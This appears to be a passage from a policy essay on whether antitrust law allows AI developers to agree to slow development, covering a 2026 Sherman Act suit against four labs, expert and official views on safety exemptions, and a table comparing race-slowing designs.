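Developers could slow down for longer if they did it together, since none would lose customers to the others. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an injunction, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

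The complaint relies on public statements and contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other leaders' favourable replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

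According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption either. Their theory makes it harder to use matching promises as a remedy for a race. If developer A publicly promises to test whenever B does, and B publicly agrees, the exchange looks much like the offer and acceptance in the complaint.

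Competition lawyers have reason to be suspicious of agreements among AI developers to slow down. If each developer spends $1 billion on faster training only to keep up with the others, an agreement saves each of them $1 billion even if the danger is imaginary, while customers wait longer for better products. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from a society of professional engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work.

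The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One favoured "business review letters", in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a plan, and warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected answers and no count, so they show some of the arguments but not how many experts hold each view.

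Others disagree about whether existing law is enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

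Officials are sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had nevertheless tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

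Guidance could make it safer for developers to share dangerous test results while each sets its own release date. That would help them learn from one another, but they would still be racing to release. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would address the race without a private agreement, but only within the country that passed it.

### The designs compared

| Design | Force it acts on | Quality of evidence | Cost to good adoption |
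|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and evaluation less tied to rivals | Reputational herding | Indirect, from fund managers, analysts and IT fashions | Low, but may discourage ambitious trials |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders, and races if damages are large | Mostly theory, with some legal precedent | Moderate where users keep most of the benefit |
| Insurance | Harm to outsiders and hidden failures | Weak: one simulation without moral hazard | Low; it may speed up adoption, including careless adoption |
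| Benefit corporations and trusts | Pressure through share prices | A few cases; Anthropic's listing is very recent | Low, but can protect haste too |
| Pilots before commitment | Cascades and early lock-in | A theoretical model with illustrative numbers | Low to moderate: some benefits arrive later |
| Staged release | Harm to outsiders | Theory and a few cases | Moderate for users outside the first group |
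| Gradual adoption by sector | Harm to outsiders that appears over time | Theory | High where delay costs lives |
| One developer's delay or waiting period | A race, slightly | Forecasts from one group's model | Low while the delay is short |
| Agreement among developers | A race | Theory, with an untested legal position | Possibly high if it weakens competition |
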